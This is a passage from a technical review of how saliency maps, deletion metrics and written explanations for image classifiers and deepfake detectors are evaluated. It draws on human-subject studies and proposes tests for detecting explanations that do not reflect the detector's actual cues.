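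One of Lobet and Chiaromonte's variants classified accurately while its maps located the shapes at close to chance, apparently because the network reached its answer early and carried it through to the coefficients. They fixed this with a better decoder, the part that lays out the coefficients. But maps that show sensible shapes don't guarantee that the model based its classification on those shapes. Changing the model solves the problem only if the new model no longer relies on the hidden cue, which has to be tested separately. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise hold that a model needs testing even if its designers call it inherently interpretable.

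### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one, which they had a 25% chance of guessing. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

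The table gives the results for bird photographs. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from the training set.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked, classifier right | Correct class picked, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
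| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

People believed most predictions, including most of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. But their study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so people may have trusted the computer even without them.

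Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the classifier's choice but not notice its mistakes. When the classifier was wrong, 53.6% of answers based on the maps correctly identified the class it had chosen, about twice the rate of guessing, but only 26.4% identified the true class.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hides information that prototype methods use. HIVE had simplified the ProtoTree explanation because pilot participants found the full version overwhelming. Even so, an explanation of the form "this part looks like that part" isn't much use to someone who can't see the likeness, and people's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own similarity scores.

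Participants also reported how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. By that standard, the filtered fake-face detector's 1.4-point loss in accuracy seems acceptable, but the question was hypothetical. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their scores, which is a reason to discount the self-reported benefits in the 84-person fake-face survey.

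Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group that saw no explanations. They asked 320 people whether a ResNet-34's label for an image was right. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images that the network also mislabelled. Everyone saw the network's confidence score.

| Shown with the confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
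|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The map of the most prominent object came from a separate network and did not depend on the classifier, like the detector-blind controls for the review photographs. On ImageNet, it did about as well as the two real explanations. On dog breeds, the mask and the similar images significantly worsened people's performance. The paper states more broadly that attribution maps hurt performance on dog breeds, but the small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant.

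Explanations look more helpful when adversarial images are left out and the results are reweighted to match how often easy and hard photographs occur. On ImageNet, the classifier alone was 80.8% accurate, people with only the confidence score 84.8%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. Accuracy also rose with the classifier-blind map, so the heatmaps may have helped mainly by directing attention to the object. Similar training images gave the best result on ordinary dog photographs (82.9%) but reduced accuracy on adversarial ones, where they often showed a nearly identical breed.

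### Predicting what the classifier will do

Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 1,150 participants predict a classifier's outputs for new images. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and explanation maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without maps. Each participant saw only one kind of map. They defined usefulness as accuracy after training with maps divided by accuracy after training without them, so 1 means no benefit.

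| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

*Significantly better than no map.

A husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. Several maps helped people a little in predicting how a classifier would label leaves from two plant families that shape alone can't separate. No map helped people predict when an ImageNet network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

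Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the network used the ears doesn't help if both foxes' ears look alike. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. The evidence for this pattern comes largely from three datasets that also differ in other ways, so it is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, imperceptible cues are the extreme case, because a highlighted cheek looks the same in a real face and a generated one.

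In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME, which perturbs parts of the image and observes how the output changes. They analysed responses from 166 graduates in computing-related subjects, each assigned to one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with their saliency maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

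| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3* | 21.3* |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40%* |

*Significantly worse than Grad-CAM.

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so people apparently couldn't tell which maps helped them more. The experiment had no group without maps, and participants performed poorly in absolute terms. A ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the six images were typical, someone who answered "correct" every time would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, well below the 37% error rate for Grad-CAM.

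These designs suggest a way to test whether the filtered fake-face maps help anyone. Three groups would study the same faces, one with the detector's maps, one without maps, and one with maps made without the detector. All three would then try to spot the fakes among new faces, half of them real, without maps. Finally, they would predict the detector's answers on a set that includes extra examples of its mistakes. The first test would measure how well people learned to spot fakes and the second how well they can predict the detector, but neither would show that the maps are faithful.

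### Do automatic scores track people?

Automatic scores mostly don't predict how useful an explanation is to people. In HIVE, location scores, which check whether a map falls on the labelled object, had a near-zero correlation with people's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that such scores had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with human accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and negligible ones elsewhere. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, maps with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

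Kares and colleagues report more mixed results. Grad-CAM helped people most, but guided backpropagation had the best values on four of seven automatic measures. Within a method, better deletion scores and better location scores were each associated with better human estimates for two of the three maps. For several other measures, better scores were associated with worse human estimates.

The evidence for all these links is weak. Each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis adjusted for differences between participants but not between classes. A single class that happened to be easy to judge could therefore produce a significant association.

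The clearest agreement comes from *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, in which Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the most important parts of an image and asked them to classify it. The researchers chose these parts using other people's eye movements or hand-drawn selections, Grad-CAM, or XRAI, a method that highlights connected regions. A ResNet classified the same parts.

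People could easily interpret Grad-CAM fragments of indoor scenes and landscapes but not of objects, and the reverse was true for XRAI fragments. The network's performance largely matched people's on these fragments, but diverged from it on fragments that people had chosen. A network's accuracy may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for people's when a machine selects the fragments, but not when people do.

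The task measures whether a fragment is enough to recognise the scene, but the classifier may not have used that fragment. Müller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which maps of human eye movements scored higher on faithfulness to a network than four explanation methods did, although the viewers knew nothing about the network. Either people and the network happened to use similar regions, or the score measures something other than how well a map shows the network's reasons.

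### Why deletion tests mislead

A deletion test creates unfamiliar images, and it also requires choosing what to fill the deleted regions with. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested over 15 attribution methods on one ResNet50 and found that the ranking depended heavily on the fill. A researcher could therefore choose a fill that favours a particular method.

This happens even in a linear model. Suppose a dark pixel has brightness 0.1 and weight 2, and a bright pixel has brightness 0.9 and weight 1. Turning the dark pixel black changes the score by 0.2, and turning the bright one black changes it by 0.9, so the bright pixel matters more under this test. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score twice as much for the dark pixel. Picard and colleagues prove that black fill favours methods such as gradient times pixel value, and that uniform noise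 favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

The insertion test, which adds pixels back to an empty image, ranks methods more consistently. However, 80% of its score comes from images far from anything familiar to the network, while most of the deletion score comes from more familiar images. None of the existing fills that were tested both removed the evidence and kept the image familiar.

One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the holes, as ROAR does, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar to it. Cai and colleagues removed the top-ranked 90% of each image and retrained. On this test, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random maps. The researchers attribute this to evidence that the deletion leaves behind, especially pixels with negative values in the map.

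Such pixels can still be informative. Suppose a network gives "kite" and "parachute" equal scores, and a patch of sky then adds 1 to the score for "kite" and 2 to the score for "parachute". If these are the only classes, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 27%, so an accurate map marks the sky as evidence against "kite". The deletion removes the positive pixels first and leaves the sky, which the retrained network can learn to use to recognise kites.

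Cai and colleagues keep the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and delete the rest. To save time and stay close to the original network, they retrain only its last layer, which they estimate is 100 times faster than full retraining. In a separate run, they delete the top-ranked pixels instead, then measure the gap between the two accuracy curves. A larger gap is better. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, the gap was 2.8 for the plain gradient, 9.6 for SmoothGrad and 21.5 for integrated gradients. On a Swin transformer, it was 3.3 for integrated gradients and 30.1 for a version that also averages over noise.

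They support the new test partly by noting that it ranks the methods as theory predicts on the smaller datasets, which is a little circular. The test also favors integrated gradients, because deleted pixels take their values from the blank image that method starts from. The shape of the kept region could still reveal the class, as it did with selector networks, although freezing most of the network limits its ability to learn such a code.

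Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, make the test images familiar to the network in another way, by training it on images with one patch missing. They then compare each patch's importance in the map with the drop in output when that patch is removed. One limitation is that the network they test has learned to cope with missing patches. Another is that deleting one patch at a time reveals little about redundant evidence, such as the race cue in chest X-rays.

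None of these repairs helps with a cue that covers the whole image, because the cue survives in whatever part of the image is left. In the linear example, suppose the one-level pattern makes images of one class score +5.9 and images of the other −5.9. Keeping any tenth of the image still gives about +0.59 and −0.59, which a retrained last layer could separate perfectly, so every map would pass, including a random one. Filtering the suspected pattern out of the whole image is a more suitable test for such a cue, because it removes the cue itself rather than pixels selected using the map.

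Researchers can also optimise for the deletion score itself. According to Cai and colleagues, Wang and Wang's *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* shows that an optimiser can search directly for the order of deletions that changes the output most. The resulting explanation scores very well, although it wasn't designed to describe the model's behaviour. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains the classifier itself so that its explanations score better. This may produce a classifier whose evidence is more concentrated, but its deletion score no longer counts as independent support. FORGrad's tuned cut-off had a milder form of the same problem.

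### Reasons "grounded in visible evidence"

Written explanations could identify what matters in a highlighted region, which a heatmap does not. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems labelled 200,000 images as real or fake and gave two explanations of each, one technical and one simple. The rules required both to be "grounded in visible evidence". For a fake, this meant naming the suspicious object or region and the flaw in it, such as an impossible shadow or malformed text.

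Detection and explanation each counted for half of the final score. Most of the explanation score came from a language model that checked whether each technical explanation named the same objects and flaws as a reference text. The winning team scored 0.942 for detection, 0.528 for objects and 0.421 for flaws.

Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) used a model to write the reference texts in *XPlainVerse*. For each fake, the model saw the altered image, the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the differences between the two images, then described visible signs of manipulation. The reference is therefore an informed account of what the editing did to the picture. The scoring does not examine the detector, so a system that detects fakes entirely by invisible traces would lose no points for doing so.

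The scores are also hard to read as percentages of a perfect score, because five people who independently described the same ten fakes had an agreement of only 0.50 on objects and 0.44 on flaws. The winner's scores are close to these, but the comparison is rough because the winner was scored against model-written texts. Evaluators also preferred the informed, fluent model-written explanations to human ones, by 61.8% to 30.0%.

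An explanation can fluently describe visible flaws even when the verdict was based on invisible traces. All five finalists used a detector built on the vision network DINOv3 and a language model from the Qwen family to write the explanations. Some teams passed information from the detector to the language model, so the explanation may reflect what the detector relied on, but this doesn't establish that it does. A language model that receives only the image and the verdict "fake" will look for a visible flaw to describe, and most pictures contain something that seems wrong, such as an odd shadow.

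There is some reason to suspect that this happens. Evaluators judged 46.1% of the benchmark's filtered fakes to be manipulated and 44.9% to be real, while the best detector in the competition scored 0.948. The two tests used different samples, and people may overlook flaws that a network can detect. Still, if the visible evidence were as obvious as the written explanations suggest, people should have identified more of the fakes.

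Simpler wording can make an explanation easier to understand, but it doesn't make it correct. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rewrite a fake-image detector's technical explanations in everyday language. Fifteen participants found the new versions significantly easier and clearer, but not significantly more accurate. Most also felt more confident about spotting fakes in future. All ten images they saw were manipulated, so the study couldn't show whether that confidence was justified.

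### Catching a made-up reason

An ordinary fake contains both the visible flaw and the invisible trace, so researchers can't tell from the verdict which one the detector used. They would have to separate the two. The table shows the expected verdicts for a detector that uses only the flaw or only the trace.

| Image | Detector uses the flaw | Detector uses the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw and trace both present | Fake | Fake |
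| Flaw repaired, trace kept | Real | Fake |
| Flaw kept, trace removed | Fake | Real |
| Neither present | Real | Real |

The second row is fairly easy to produce because each edited fake in the benchmark has an original. If the explanation cites a flawed hand, the tester can copy the hand from the original photograph into the fake. Copying a patch of the same size somewhere else would show whether the join itself affects the detector. For the third row, the tester could match the fake's fine detail to the original's or give both images the same compression history, then check that viewers can still see the flaw. If a detector uses both cues, its score would change partway in each row, and the size of the change would measure how much the stated reason mattered.

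The writer needs a separate test. Researchers could give it genuine photographs labeled "fake". If it describes flaws in them as specifically as it does for actual fakes, its text is based on the verdict rather than the image. People who don't know the verdict could then look for the flaws it described. This would catch invented defects, but passing would show only that the writer describes images accurately. The detector may still have relied on features the writer didn't mention.

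Such a text can still be useful. If it describes a street sign as gibberish, a moderator can zoom in and check, and gibberish on the sign is evidence of manipulation whether or not the detector used it. But the system should present the text as a second opinion, because a moderator who finds nothing wrong with the sign still doesn't know why the detector labeled the image fake.
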